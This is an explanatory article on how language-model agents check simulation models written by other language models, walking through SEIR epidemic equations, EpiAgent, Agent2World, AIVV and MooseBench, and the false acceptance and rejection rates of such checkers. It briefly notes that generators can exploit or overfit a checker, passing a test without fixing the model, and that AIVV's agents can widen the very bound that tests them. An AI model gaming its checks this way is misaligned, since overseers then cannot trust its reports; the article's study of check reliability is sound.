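# Using language models to check scientific models built by language models: what each check establishes and how reliable it is

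## What do verification, validation and feedback mean in scientific modelling?

A simulation model is a computer program that imitates a real system, such as an epidemic, a production line or a loaded bridge, so that people can study how the system would behave without experimenting on it. Specialists used to write these programs by hand. Since about 2023, large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to produce text and code, have been writing them too, and other language models often check the result. The researchers who build these language-model systems take the terms verification, validation and calibration from a much older literature on simulation, but do not always use them with their original meanings.

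### The SEIR model

A common model of infectious disease, SEIR, sorts a population into four compartments: S for the susceptible, who can catch the disease; E for the exposed, who carry the infection but cannot yet pass it on; I for the infectious; and R for the recovered, whom the model treats as immune. Datta, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Framework for Epidemiological Modeling*, write it as four differential equations, one for the rate of change of each compartment:

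dS/dt = −βSI/N

dE/dt = βSI/N − σE

dI/dt = σE − γI

dR/dt = γI

Here N is the total population, S + E + I + R. The transmission rate β is the number of people one infectious person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible. Only a fraction S/N of the population is susceptible, so I infectious people cause βSI/N new infections per day. Exposed people become infectious at rate σ, after an average time of 1/σ. Infectious people recover at rate γ, after an average time of 1/γ.

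If β = 0.5, σ = 0.25 and γ = 0.2 per day, people take an average of four days to become infectious and stay infectious for an average of five. In a city where almost everyone is susceptible, 100 infectious people cause about 50 infections a day, while about 20 of the 100 recover. Each infects an average of 2.5 others (β/γ) before recovering, a figure epidemiologists call the basic reproduction number.

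Every term subtracted in one equation is added in another, so the four rates add up to zero and the population stays constant. A modeller can include deaths, vaccination or waning immunity by adding compartments and flows. To run the model, a program starts from initial counts, then adds and subtracts the flows at each short time step.

Calibration finds values for parameters that the equations leave unspecified, such as the rates, by adjusting them until the model's output fits observed data. A program runs the model with trial values, measures the gap between the simulated and reported curves, changes the values to shrink the gap, and repeats. Datta and colleagues, whose system EpiAgent uses language models to build epidemic simulators, measure the gap as the mean squared error in infections and deaths, plus the same error in their changes from one time step to the next.

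A model can fit the data closely even when the data don't determine its rates. Early in an outbreak, SEIR infections grow exponentially at a rate r that satisfies (r + σ)(r + γ) = βσ. With σ at 0.25, infections double roughly every five days whether β = 0.5 and γ = 0.2 or β = 0.35 and γ = 0.1. Early case counts are therefore not enough to distinguish the two models, although the basic reproduction number is 2.5 in the first and 3.5 in the second. The simplest estimate of the share of people who must be immune for growth to stop, 1 − γ/β, is 60% in the first model and 71% in the second. A perfect vaccine given to 65% of the population would therefore prevent an epidemic in the first model but not in the second.

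### Verification and validation

Verification means checking that a model has been built and solved as specified. Validation means checking that it represents the real system well enough for its purpose. *Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling* (2025) uses the customary short forms, "building the model right" for verification and "building the right model" for validation.

The longer form needs a third element between reality and the program, made up of the equations, assumptions and starting conditions. *Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics* (Oberkampf and Trucano, 2002) calls this the conceptual model. Verification compares the program with the conceptual model, and the program's numerical solution with exact or highly accurate solutions, without using real-world data. Validation compares the results with measurements.

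Typing γE where the specification has σE is a verification error, and so is choosing a bad time step. With γ = 0.2 per day and steps of a week, a simple program subtracts 1.4 times the infectious compartment in a single step, so the number of infectious people can fall below zero even though every equation is right. A flawless program can still fail validation. If the disease confers immunity for only a year, the four equations lack the necessary flow from R back to S, and the model may work well for the first three months of an outbreak but be useless for the next five years.

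This is why Sargent (2015), in *An Introductory Tutorial on Verification and Validation of Simulation Models*, ties validity to use. A model that has to answer several questions needs validating for each one, and the modeller should set the required accuracy before development or very early in it. Sargent also applies validation to the conceptual model, before anyone compares outputs. The main technique for this is face validation, in which experts on the real system examine the flowchart or equations and judge whether they are reasonable.

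Neither verification nor validation provides proof. Oberkampf and Trucano hold that tests can disprove a model of physics but never prove it correct, and that validation applies to individual results, never to a whole code. They also want verification done before validation, because errors can cancel. For example, if an SEIR program mistakenly halves the infection term and calibration doubles the transmission rate β to compensate, the program will fit the data exactly as well as a correct one.

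Calibration is a poor substitute for verification or validation. Oberkampf and Trucano accept that it is necessary for nearly all complex processes, but they object to calling the resulting agreement validation, since the modeller has tuned the parameters to produce it. Data held back from the fitting make a better test, though they have limits too. In *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models*, Frochte and Schmidt (2026) asked language models to model a battery-driven motor from simulated measurements. One of the resulting models matched the data almost to the level of the sensor noise, including an experiment kept out of the fitting and five more that no language model had seen. Yet its motor drew 32.9 kJ of electrical energy and delivered 62.1 kJ of mechanical energy, which violates conservation of energy. The language model had fitted two numbers separately that are one physical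 constant in such a motor. More measurements of the same kind would not have revealed the error, but comparing power in with power out revealed it immediately.

### One word, several checks

These meanings have never been universal. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers defined verification as evaluating whether the products of one development phase meet the requirements set by the previous phase, and validation as testing whether a program meets specific requirements. Neither definition refers to the real world. Oberkampf and Trucano expected long-term confusion as software engineers and simulation specialists worked together.

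Recent papers use "verification" for different kinds of checks. *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* (Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira, 2026) compares earlier systems that build simulations with language models, and lists under "verification" everything from running the model, to checking its format, to comparing it with published results. *MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) uses the word for two checks: whether the commands execute, and whether the resulting model represents the intended physics. In *VFEAgent* (Zhang, Lao and colleagues, 2026), verification includes analysing the code before anything runs, while the "validation" agent audits a specification extracted from an engineering drawing. *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (2026) extends verification to whether a finished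 design meets the limits in the building code.

The meaning of "valid" shifts in the same way. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira call a factory model valid when its behaviour agrees with a reference model they wrote, within 5% for throughput and 15% for waiting times. The comparison uses no factory measurements, so it is verification in the older vocabulary. They leave validation against the real system to the human modeller.

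The gap between the weakest sense and the stronger ones is large. In *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026), three language models wrote input files for MOOSE, a simulator for coupled physical processes, and repaired them using only error messages. After repair, 39–40% of the 220 test cases ran, by a fairly lenient test, but fell short of the requested physics when scored on matching equations and conditions. In the factory study, removing the requirement that a model build and run before acceptance only reduced the number of valid models from 24 of 27 to 23.

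### Generators, checkers and judges

A language-model agent is a language model inside a larger program, the harness, which lets it use tools such as a file editor, a command line or a simulator and respond to what it observes. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira use "agent" only for systems in which the language model decides which tools to use and when. In a fixed workflow, the designer sets the order of the steps in advance.

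The generator is the agent or language model that produces the work, and a checker is any program, language model or person that accepts or rejects it. Most systems join the two in a loop. A typical example is the system Lei and colleagues built for structural simulation. The agent writes a script for one step of the model and runs it on a temporary copy. It then checks the copy by reading back properties such as the number of elements and inspecting a rendered image. If the checks pass, the step becomes part of the model. Otherwise, the agent diagnoses the fault, revises the script and checks again. After a set number of failures, it asks an engineer.

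Human modellers have long worked in much the same way. Sargent describes revising a model and repeating verification and validation after every change, sometimes with an independent team that reports problems to the developers. Feedback is the information returned to the generator. It can be as simple as an error message. Performance feedback is more detailed and gives instructions for the next version, based on the model's errors, its fit to data and earlier verdicts. In *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) say that separating proposing from verifying makes such loops possible, but warn that systems can exploit or overfit the checker. An agent that revises a model until it passes a test may therefore have satisfied the test without fixing the model.

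A deterministic check is fixed code that gives the same verdict whenever it receives the same input. For an SEIR program, it might add the four compartments at every time step and reject the model if the total changes. Such a check is easy to repeat and inspect, but it covers only what its programmer thought to include. A judge is a language model that reads the work and gives a verdict. It can address questions that nobody has a formula for, such as whether a projected wave looks right for a scenario in which only people over 65 receive boosters. However, the judge doesn't follow a fixed rule, and it may give a different verdict if it reads the same work again.

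A deterministic check can still give the wrong answer. Song and colleagues' code reconstructs the equations in a MOOSE file and compares them term by term with the intended equations. In their benchmark, experts supply the intended equations. In ordinary use, a language model extracts them from the user's request, and if it misreads the request, the code will check the file against the wrong equations. An expert's reference can also be wrong. When Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira compared agent-built models of a welding workshop with a published model, the disagreement exposed an error in the published one.

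The use of language models as judges comes from the evaluation of chatbots. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues popularised it in 2023 with *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Because human ratings of open-ended answers were slow and expensive, they asked strong language models to choose between answers. They found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. They were mostly measuring preference, whereas whether a simulator conserves its population does not depend on what readers like.

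### Two ways for a checker to be wrong

A checker's false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts, and its false rejection rate is the share of correct outputs that it rejects. Measuring these rates requires outputs already known to be correct or wrong. *FEM-Bench* (Mohammadzadeh, Shor and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to software tests written by language models, counting a test as good only if it passes a correct program and fails programs with known faults.

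*Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026) examines simulators of processes such as loan approval, which language models wrote and which were then used to answer what-if questions. The usual check is to run a simulator on the recorded inputs and see whether it reproduces the recorded outcomes. One simulator ignored how long each applicant took to complete a form and always assumed one day. It still passed the check perfectly, because every applicant on record had taken one day. For an applicant who finished in one second, it predicted a time that was a full day too late.

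On one platform, 2,254 answers passed this history check, but 202 of them were wrong when judged against independently checked reference simulators. Abdul-Muumin and colleagues then applied their own checker, Vouch, which varies the kind of input the question is about and tests whether the output responds as the rules of the process require.

| | Vouch accepted | Vouch rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
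| Wrong answers | 0 | 202 | 202 |
| Correct answers | 1,929 | 123 | 2,052 |

On these answers, Vouch had a false acceptance rate of zero and a false rejection rate of 6% (123 of 2,052). Both rates matter because a checker that rejected every answer would also have a false acceptance rate of zero. Researchers also use other measures, such as Cohen's kappa, which is the agreement between two raters corrected for the agreement expected by chance.

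Neither rate alone gives the chance that an accepted answer is right, because that also depends on how often the generator errs. Of the answers that passed the history check here, 9% were wrong. Where the programs made no mistakes, the same check would have passed no wrong answers, and Vouch added nothing. An epidemic model written by an agent might receive a PASS from a program that adds up its compartments, a language model that has read its projections, and an epidemiologist. What can we conclude from each kind of checker's PASS?

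## How do pipelines divide these roles among agents?

The value of a PASS depends on what information the checker had and whether a FAIL would have stopped the model. Both depend on how the system's designers divided the work. EpiAgent, an epidemic-modelling system by Datta and colleagues, divides it unusually finely, with separate agents to check structure, judge plausibility, diagnose failures and write instructions for the next attempt.

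### From a written scenario to a simulator

EpiAgent takes in a scenario in plain English, observed infections and deaths, a list of constraints and a partly written program. Its main case study comes from the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which combines long-term projections from many models. One of the Hub's rounds has six scenarios, which pair three booster policies with two rates of immune escape, the process by which a changing virus evades existing immunity. Boosters are either not recommended, recommended for people who are immunocompromised or aged 65 and over, or recommended for everyone eligible. The rate of immune escape is 20% or 50% a year.

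The system first searches epidemiology textbooks for passages close in meaning to the scenario and adds them to the prompt. A language model then drafts a flow graph, a diagram of the compartments and the permitted movements between them. For a booster campaign, the SEIR graph needs an extra compartment for the vaccinated, with an arrow from S and another back to S for when the vaccine wears off.

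The graph must pass two tests before any code is written. First, it must obey hard constraints on movement, such as a ban on going straight from S to R without an infection. Then a language model compares the graph with the scenario and looks for an epidemiological reason for each arrow. If the graph fails, the system adds the reasons for the failure to the prompt and asks for a new draft. Checking at this stage makes sense because a graph with five compartments and a few arrows is far easier to inspect than the program built from it.

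Next, a planner agent turns the graph into a simulator by filling in the skeleton, a partly written program that fixes the inputs, time steps and outputs but leaves the epidemiology blank. If the program crashes, the planner receives the full error message and tries again, up to a set number of times. If it runs, a standard optimiser calibrates the disease parameters. The planner cannot change the optimiser's settings, so it can improve the fit only by changing the model. By default, all six scenarios share the same fitted parameters, so any difference between their projections must come from the vaccination and immune escape in the model.

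EpiAgent verifies and validates the simulator after calibration. The order matters because calibration can expose hidden faults. For example, the optimiser may choose parameters that fit the data well but make the number of exposed people negative. If the simulator passes both checks and its fitting error is below a threshold, EpiAgent returns it. If not, a feedback agent turns the verdict and the error into instructions, and the planner writes another version.

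The published pseudocode leaves two gaps in this loop. First, the loop never revises a flow graph that has passed. The planner may add a compartment in response to later feedback, but the new compartment goes into the code without a graph check. Since the verification agent compares the code with the approved graph, it would then have to reject the requested change or overlook the mismatch. Second, when the loop reaches its maximum number of versions, it returns a "final validated" simulator whether or not that simulator passed. Anyone who receives a model from such a loop therefore also needs to see the last verdict.

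### What each agent reads and what it can stop

Datta and colleagues define five roles for the stage that follows the graph.

| Agent | Reads | Returns | Can it block a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | The code, the approved graph, and the simulator's states and parameters | PASS or FAIL, with a log of violations | Yes, for breaking a hard constraint |
| Validation | The projections and the scenario descriptions | PASS, WARN or FAIL, with a diagnosis such as a missing mechanism | Yes, for implausible results or a poor match to the scenario |
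| Reasoning | The logs and the fitted parameters | An explanation of the structural cause of a failure | No |
| Feedback | The verdicts, the fitting error and the diagnosis | Instructions for changing the model | No |
| Planner | The feedback and the history of earlier versions | The next design and its code | No, it is the generator |

The validation agent looks for faults that break no hard constraint. Suppose the planner writes an SEIR simulator that ignores the booster policy. Its population stays constant, its compartments never go negative, and it may fit past deaths well, so the verification agent finds no numerical fault. But the simulator produces the same curve under all three policies. Datta and colleagues call this kind of failure scenario collapse and rely on the validation agent to detect it.

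Only the verification and validation agents can withhold approval. The pseudocode combines their verdicts into one and accepts the model only if the result is PASS, but it does not define how a WARN counts. In the final assessment that Datta and colleagues publish, verification and validation are both marked PASS, feedback is marked ACTIONABLE, and the decision is ACCEPTED. ACTIONABLE means that the feedback agent still had improvements to suggest. Accepting the model anyway is reasonable, since almost any model could be better, but a serious flaw would not prevent acceptance if only the feedback agent noticed it.

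The reasoning agent's role is less clear. Datta and colleagues say it finds the causes of failure, which the feedback agent turns into instructions. In their pseudocode, however, the reasoning step runs before verification and validation, and the feedback step receives only the verdict and the fitting error. If the software follows the pseudocode, the human user gets the reasoning agent's explanation with the finished model, but the explanation doesn't affect the next version.

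### Which steps run as code

Datta and colleagues describe the whole verification and validation stage as a set of modules driven by language models. Fixed code handles most of the surrounding work. It searches the textbook index, runs the simulator, captures error messages, calibrates the parameters and computes the fitting error. Language models draft the graph, write the simulator, give the verdicts and write the feedback.

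Datta and colleagues assign the hard constraints to agents, though code could also check them. Rules such as "no compartment may be negative" or "nobody leaves the deceased compartment" would take only a few lines each. The sample outputs they publish are prose, with a list of things to check and remarks on the results. They note that the exact checks may vary, in part because the language models' output is somewhat random. They start with the temperature setting, which controls this randomness, at zero and raise it only when a model keeps repeating itself. This makes the verdicts more repeatable but not deterministic.

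The difference matters even for a rule as simple as conservation of population. Suppose a simulator caps new infections at the number of susceptible people when it subtracts them from S, but adds the uncapped number to E. A program that adds up the compartments every week would report a surplus as soon as the cap applied. A language model reading the code would have to detect that two similarly named variables hold different quantities. It may well do so, but its PASS would still be based on the code rather than on measured output.

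The published samples include peak infections and total deaths for each scenario, so the validation agent probably had simulation results to read. It is unclear whether any agent received the weekly population totals. In one sample, the feedback agent asks for the next version to check conservation itself, which suggests that fixed code was not already doing so.

### Strong and weak models in each role

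EpiAgent uses three language models from OpenAI. GPT-4o-mini drafts the flow graphs. GPT-4.1 plans and writes the simulators, because Datta and colleagues judged that these steps need the most reasoning. The smaller and cheaper GPT-4.1-mini handles verification, validation and feedback.

They say that this saves money "without sacrificing correctness", but they didn't measure the checking agents' false acceptance or false rejection rates. They did test the effect of removing parts of the pipeline, such as the graph check. Such a test can show that a check catches some errors, but not how many it misses.

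Using a smaller model as the checker assumes that checking a simulator is easier than writing one. This is plausible for some errors, since it takes less skill to see that an arrow runs from S to R than to design a model of waning immunity. Other errors are harder to see because the checker needs the knowledge that the generator lacked. A checker that does not know that a vaccine's protection fades will not notice that the arrow from the vaccinated compartment back to S is missing. When Datta and colleagues compared models as generators, the smaller ones depended more on the skeleton and violated epidemiological constraints more often when they lacked explicit guidance. This does not prove that small models are poor checkers, but it is a reason to test how well they check.

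Datta and colleagues presented a later version of the paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. It adds tests of an open model, Qwen-Coder, and two stronger models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, as planner and generator. They concluded that simpler models suffice for EpiAgent. GPT-4.1-mini remained the checker, so this conclusion only concerns which models to use for writing the simulator.

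*EpidemIQs* (Samaei, Sahneh and colleagues, 2025), another epidemic-modelling system, assigns the same two language models the other way round. Its pipeline goes from a research question to a finished paper, using epidemic models in which disease spreads through a network of contacts. "Scientist" agents running on GPT-4.1 plan each phase and assign tasks, such as searching the literature or analysing data, to specialist agents running on GPT-4.1 Mini. Each scientist then reviews the results for errors, contradictions and gaps, and repeats the work until it judges the answer good enough or reaches a limit.

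Here the stronger model reviews the weaker model's work, which avoids the main worry about EpiAgent. But the scientist also reviews its own plan and conclusions. If it chose the wrong kind of network at the start, the reflection step relies on the same model to notice the mistake. A Vision Expert also examines the simulation results, and fixed code confirms that each team's output contains all the required fields. The code triggers a retry if the recovery rate is missing, but it doesn't check whether the rate suits the disease.

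Samaei and colleagues also offer a mode in which a person reviews every phase and can ask for more work before the next one starts. In their tests, every run finished, at an average cost of $1.57, and human reviewers rated the results 7.98 out of 10 on average. But the task success rate was 79%, so a finished paper did not mean that the checks along the way had caught every failure.

### Testing a program by using it

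*Agent2World* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) assigns different methods of checking to different agents. The system writes world models, which are programs that predict how an environment changes after each action, for purposes such as robot control and text games. A Deep Researcher agent searches the web for details missing from the description, and a Model Developer agent writes the program. Two other agents then test it.

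The Unit Tester reads the description and the program and writes small tests, each of which runs part of the program and compares the result with an expected value. It falls between a judge and a deterministic check. Ordinary code runs the tests and determines whether they pass, but a language model chooses what to test and what values to expect, and it may misread the description.

The Simulation Tester uses the program as a player would. It tries actions, pursues goals and examines the resulting sequence of events for problems such as an unreachable goal. For an epidemic simulator, a unit test might start with 100 infectious people and check that the right number recover after a day, while a simulation tester might run a whole winter with and without boosters and check whether the results make sense.

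If either tester rejects the program, the Model Developer receives their combined reports and tries again, for two or three rounds depending on the benchmark. As in EpiAgent, the pipeline returns the last version even if it never passed both testers.

Hu and colleagues measured what each agent contributed on a benchmark of 18 simulated environments, using GPT-4.1-mini for every role. Accuracy is how well the program predicts the next state, the reward and whether the episode has ended. Return is how well a planning algorithm performs when it relies on the program, scaled so that 0 matches random actions and 1 matches planning with the true environment.

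| Version of Agent2World | Accuracy | Return |
|---|---|---|
| All agents | 0.544 | 0.481 |
| Without the Deep Researcher | 0.520 | 0.294 |
| Without the Simulation Tester | 0.528 | 0.304 |
| Without the Unit Tester | 0.407 | 0.242 |

Removing the Unit Tester lowered both accuracy and return the most. Removing the Simulation Tester barely changed accuracy but cut the return by more than a third. This supports the reason for dividing the roles, which is that a program can predict most single steps correctly and still lead to bad plans. The Simulation Tester, which tried to use the program, helped fix such errors. These results are only indirect evidence of the testers' reliability, because they show how much the finished programs improved, not how often either tester was right.

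The types of error also changed between rounds. In the first version, five of the 18 programs had functions with the wrong number or type of inputs, and two had dynamics errors, meaning that states or rewards evolved incorrectly. After one round of feedback, the input errors fell to two, but the dynamics errors rose to eight. Some of these were probably there from the start, hidden by simpler errors. By the last round, one input error and two dynamics errors remained. A pipeline that stops once the code runs cleanly would stop at about the point where the dynamics errors become visible.

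Hu and colleagues also used the testers' verdicts, along with other quality filters, to select 1,526 of 2,400 runs as training examples for a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. On one benchmark, the share of the model's programs that were valid enough to execute rose from 28% to 45%. When verdicts are used to select training data, a false acceptance can do lasting harm because the model may learn the error.

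### A numerical gate and a council of models

*AIVV* (Kwon, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) runs fixed code first and calls language models only when that code raises an alarm. The system monitors the heading of a simulated underwater vehicle and must tell real faults from false alarms caused by noise or sharp turns. The paper calls this task "validation" and uses "verification" for judging how the vehicle responds after a fault, so neither word has its usual meaning in simulation.

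A small neural network predicts the heading, and a gate called the Sentry compares the prediction with the measurement. The Sentry flags a reading if the error exceeds a bound, which Kwon and colleagues initially set so that about 95% of normal readings should fall inside it. Three agents, each running on a different language model, then vote on the flagged reading:

- The Requirements Engineer compares the vehicle's behaviour with written requirements.
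- The Failure Manager assesses how severe the deviation is and whether the vehicle is recovering.
- The System Engineer considers whether the neural network's prediction is to blame.

If at least two council members vote FAIL, the system reports a fault. Otherwise, two other agents adjust the neural network or the bound on a temporary copy, and the Sentry tests the reading again. The copy replaces the original only if the reading now passes. If the reading still fails, the council votes again, and a majority for PASS overrides the Sentry.

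Kwon and colleagues ran the system 75 times and counted the share of runs in which it handled the failure scenario correctly.

| | Hovering | Survey pattern | Complex mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry alone | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| Sentry and council | 99% | 80% | 73% |
| Sentry, council and adjustment | 100% | 89% | 93% |

The council made a large difference, mainly by dismissing false alarms. But a single score for a whole run does not give separate rates for missed faults and false alarms, which have very different consequences for a vehicle at sea.

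The Sentry also restrained the agents that adjust the system. On the complex mission, these agents were called on 87 times per run on average, but only about 11 of their adjusted copies replaced the original. The restraint is incomplete because the agents can move the Sentry's own bound, within limits that correspond to 90% and 99% of normal readings. A reading can then pass the second test because the bound has widened.

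Role names proved a poor guide to reliability. When Kwon and colleagues kept the five language-model roles but rotated the models among them, the success rate fell from 100% to 93%, 56%, 48% and 44% in the four new arrangements. They attribute much of this to the Failure Manager, since both arrangements above 90% used a model from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family in that role. The model in every role changed at once, so the experiment cannot isolate the cause, and some failures came from badly formatted output rather than bad judgement. Still, the success rate of nearly the same set of models varied widely with which model filled which role, so EpiAgent's checkers would also need to be measured in their own roles.

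The three votes are also not fully independent. The System Engineer is instructed to treat the Failure Manager's findings as its primary signal, and these two agents form a majority, so an error by the Failure Manager can decide the outcome. The System Engineer does not always vote with the Failure Manager, however. In one published log, the Failure Manager voted FAIL on 11 of 24 occasions, while the other two agents each did so on 23.

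The council sees only the readings that the Sentry flags. The Sentry sent it about 5% of readings in the two simpler manoeuvres and about half in the complex mission. This filtering saves computing time, but if a sensor drifts slowly enough to stay within the Sentry's bound, no language model checks its readings. Kwon and colleagues therefore keep the bound tight and let the council deal with the extra false alarms. Their design depends on the Sentry missing few real faults, because the council can cancel alarms but not raise them.

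## What can a structural check establish?

A structural check tests either a model's form, such as the arrows in its flow graph, or an invariant, which is a property that must hold throughout a run. Each check detects a specific kind of fault, but doesn't test whether the results look realistic.

### Checks on an epidemic model

The simplest check compares a model's arrows with a list of forbidden ones. The list that Datta and colleagues give EpiAgent includes:

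- S to R, because nobody recovers without an infection
- S to I, because infected people must pass through the exposed stage first
- S, E, R or V (the vaccinated compartment) to D (the deceased), because only severe illness causes deaths in the model
- D to anywhere
- E or I to V, because infected people are not eligible for vaccination
- R to E, because recovered people must lose their immunity before they can catch the disease again

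A program can check a flow graph against the list exactly by looking up each arrow. If it has only the simulator's code, it must first work out the arrows. For example, a quantity subtracted from S and added to E represents an arrow from S to E.

Some of these rules hold for any epidemic, while others are modelling choices. No sensible model lets people leave D. But the ban on going from S to I would rule out the SIR model, a standard model with no exposed compartment. A FAIL on that rule shows that the model differs from the kind its designers wanted, which may not be a mistake.

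A conservation check adds up the compartments. In the SEIR model, the four rates of change sum to

(−βSI/N) + (βSI/N − σE) + (σE − γI) + γI = 0

The terms cancel for any values of β, σ and γ, so a program can compare the total with the starting population after every time step, allowing for rounding. Suppose a typing error makes the flow into I equal to γE, while the flow out of E is still σE. The sum is then (γ − σ)E. With σ = 0.25 and γ = 0.2 per day, the total falls by 50 people per day for every 1,000 exposed, and the check fails at once.

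If the same error occurs in both equations, the terms cancel again and the check passes, even though people in the model now take five days to become infectious instead of four. Conservation holds for any model in which whatever leaves one compartment enters another, so this check cannot detect a wrong rate or a flow into the wrong compartment.

The exact wording of the test matters too. EpiAgent's published sample output includes a looser version, which only requires the compartments, stored as fractions of the population, to add up to no more than 1. This version would detect an error that adds people to the population but miss one that removes them, such as the loss of 50 people a day.

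A non-negativity check tests whether any compartment falls below zero. The exact solution of the SEIR equations never goes negative, because each outflow is proportional to the compartment it leaves. For example, the outflow σE approaches zero as E does. A negative count therefore points to a fault, such as a time step that is too long, a negative rate, or a flow that doesn't depend on how many people are left in the compartment. Vaccinating 5,000 people a day, for instance, will push S below zero if it continues after S is empty.

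A programmer can suppress this signal by replacing negative values with zero. Datta and colleagues forbid this for the disease parameters, because they found that calibration often made parameters negative when the compartments did not suit the data. They consider a negative parameter a reason to change the model's structure. Yet their sample log describes a simulator that squares its rates. Squared rates are never negative, so the simulator would pass a check for negative rates even if its structure were wrong.

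Cumulative infections and deaths can never fall, but some calibrated simulators broke this rule when nothing enforced it. For example, a negative death rate moves people from the dead compartment (D) back to the infected compartment (I). The total population stays constant, so a conservation check would pass, but a check for falling cumulative deaths would catch the error.

Two models can pass all these checks and still imply different policies. The two SEIR models described earlier, with reproduction numbers of 2.5 and 3.5, have the same arrows between compartments, conserve their populations and never produce negative counts, but they give different vaccination targets, at most one of which is right.

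### A simulator that conserves people and miscounts deaths

Datta and colleagues publish part of a simulator that a language model wrote directly from a scenario, without drawing a flow graph first. With compartments as fractions of the population, it calculates four quantities for each time step of length Δt:

infections = βSI Δt

recoveries = γI Δt

deaths = f × recoveries

lost immunity = ωR Δt

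Here f is a fixed fatality fraction and ω is the rate at which immunity wanes. The program then updates the compartments:

S changes by −infections + lost immunity

I changes by +infections − recoveries − deaths

R changes by +recoveries − lost immunity

D changes by +deaths

The four changes add up to zero, so the program conserves the population. It also fits the observed data well. Datta and colleagues nevertheless call its mechanism invalid, because the program calculates deaths as a fraction of recoveries.

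The good fit is expected. Recoveries are γI Δt, so deaths are fγI Δt, which is the usual equation for deaths with a death rate of μ = fγ. While the rates stay fixed, the two versions produce identical curves, so no comparison with data can distinguish them.

The usual model and the published program give different answers to what-if questions. Let γ = 0.2 per day and f = 0.01, so μ = 0.002 per day, and suppose a new drug doubles the recovery rate. In the usual model, patients spend less time at risk, so the share of infected people who die falls from about 1% to 0.5%. In the published program, deaths per day double along with recoveries, so the share stays at 1% and the drug appears to save nobody who catches the disease.

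EpiAgent's list of forbidden arrows would have rejected this program because people go straight from S to I, with no exposed compartment in between. Datta and colleagues cite the program as an example of a forbidden arrow from R to D, but the code subtracts deaths from I, which their list allows. The list would not have caught the program's actual error, which is in how many people move, because it only restricts which compartments they can move between.

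### What EpiAgent's ablation shows

Datta and colleagues tested the graph check by removing it, in what is called an ablation. Without the check, the language model often drew invalid graphs, and they report that incorrect graphs gave incorrect projections in over 87% of cases. They do not say how they decided that a projection was incorrect. They also do not give the number of cases, so the figure could come from seven graphs out of eight or 700 out of 800.

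The figure also measures only how often a wrong graph leads to a wrong projection, not how often the language model draws a wrong graph.

The remaining cases, up to 13%, are the best argument for structural checks. In one published example, the graph has no path for losing immunity, and the projections are visibly wrong. In another, calibration compensates for an incorrect graph, and the curves look reasonable. A reader would have to see the graph to find a reason to reject that second model.

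A second ablation removed the textbook passages that EpiAgent normally adds to the prompt. The language model then tended to draw a basic SEIR graph with deaths, often without waning immunity or vaccination by age. Such a graph may contain no forbidden arrows, so a checker can detect what is missing only if it also has a list of what the scenario requires.

EpiAgent uses a language model for that comparison, with mixed results. In one published verdict, the model lists six possible shortcomings of a graph. One is that the graph has no compartment for people in hospital, although the scenarios require projections of hospitalisations. The model suggests that something outside the graph may handle hospitalisations, and marks the graph as valid.

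### Recovering the equations from the code

Fixed code can look for missing parts if it has an exact list of what the model should contain and a way to extract the same list from the program. Song and colleagues built such a check for MOOSE, the simulator for coupled physical processes. MOOSE suits this approach because its input files consist of named blocks, and each block of a type called a kernel adds a known term to the equations. Heat flow along a rod, for example, follows

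ρc ∂T/∂t − ∇·(k∇T) = 0

where T is the temperature, k is the thermal conductivity, and ρc is the heat needed to warm a unit volume by one degree. One kernel supplies the term for change over time and another supplies the term for conduction. If a language model omits the first kernel, the file still runs, but it calculates the rod's final, steady temperature instead of how the rod heats up.

The program reconstructs the equations in four steps:

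1. It reads whether the file describes a process that changes over time or a steady state.
2. It looks up each kernel in a table and records the variable, the type of term and the coefficient.
3. It records the boundary conditions, initial conditions and material properties in the same way.
4. It sets aside any kernel that is not in the table and leaves it out of the score.

The table covers 99.5% of the terms in the experts' reference files. It treats different kernels as equivalent if they encode the same type of term. The program matches variables by the terms that act on them, so different names do not count as errors.

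The Intent Fidelity Score then measures how well the file matches the intended equations and conditions:

score = 1 − (Σ wⱼ fⱼ) / (Σ wⱼ)

The sums run over a list of checkpoints. For checkpoint j, fⱼ is 1 if the file fails and 0 if it passes, and wⱼ is a weight experts chose to reflect how serious the error is. A missing time derivative has a weight of 4, a wrong main term 3, the wrong type of boundary condition 2, and a wrong value 1.

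Suppose the rod has five weighted checkpoints: the time derivative (4), the conduction term (3), a boundary condition at each end (2 each) and the conductivity (1). A file without the time derivative scores 1 − 4/12, or 0.67. A file with a tenth of the correct conductivity scores 1 − 1/12, or 0.92, although heat spreads ten times too slowly. Song and colleagues count 0.85 or more as a good score, so the second file would pass.

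Their benchmark, MooseBench, has 220 cases, of which 102 cover heat conduction and 50 cover flow through porous material. The other 68 cover elastic and permanent deformation and phase-field models, which describe processes such as the growth of crystal grains. Each case pairs a description in ordinary engineering language with a reference file written by an expert.

Song and colleagues compared two ways of producing a working file. In execution-only repair, the language model writes the file directly, then revises it using feedback from running it. With equation-level feedback, the model first lists the intended terms and conditions and writes the file from that list. Fixed code reports any mismatch between the list and the file, and the model makes up to two revisions. In both methods, another program fills in mechanical details such as missing parameters. The table gives shares of all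 220 cases.

| Model | Repair | Ran | Ran and scored at least 0.85 | Ran but scored below 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Execution only | 83.2% | 43.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Equation-level | 91.4% | 60.0% | 31.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | Execution only | 82.3% | 42.3% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Equation-level | 86.8% | 56.8% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Execution only | 74.1% | 35.0% | 39.1% |
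| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Equation-level | 87.7% | 60.0% | 27.7% |

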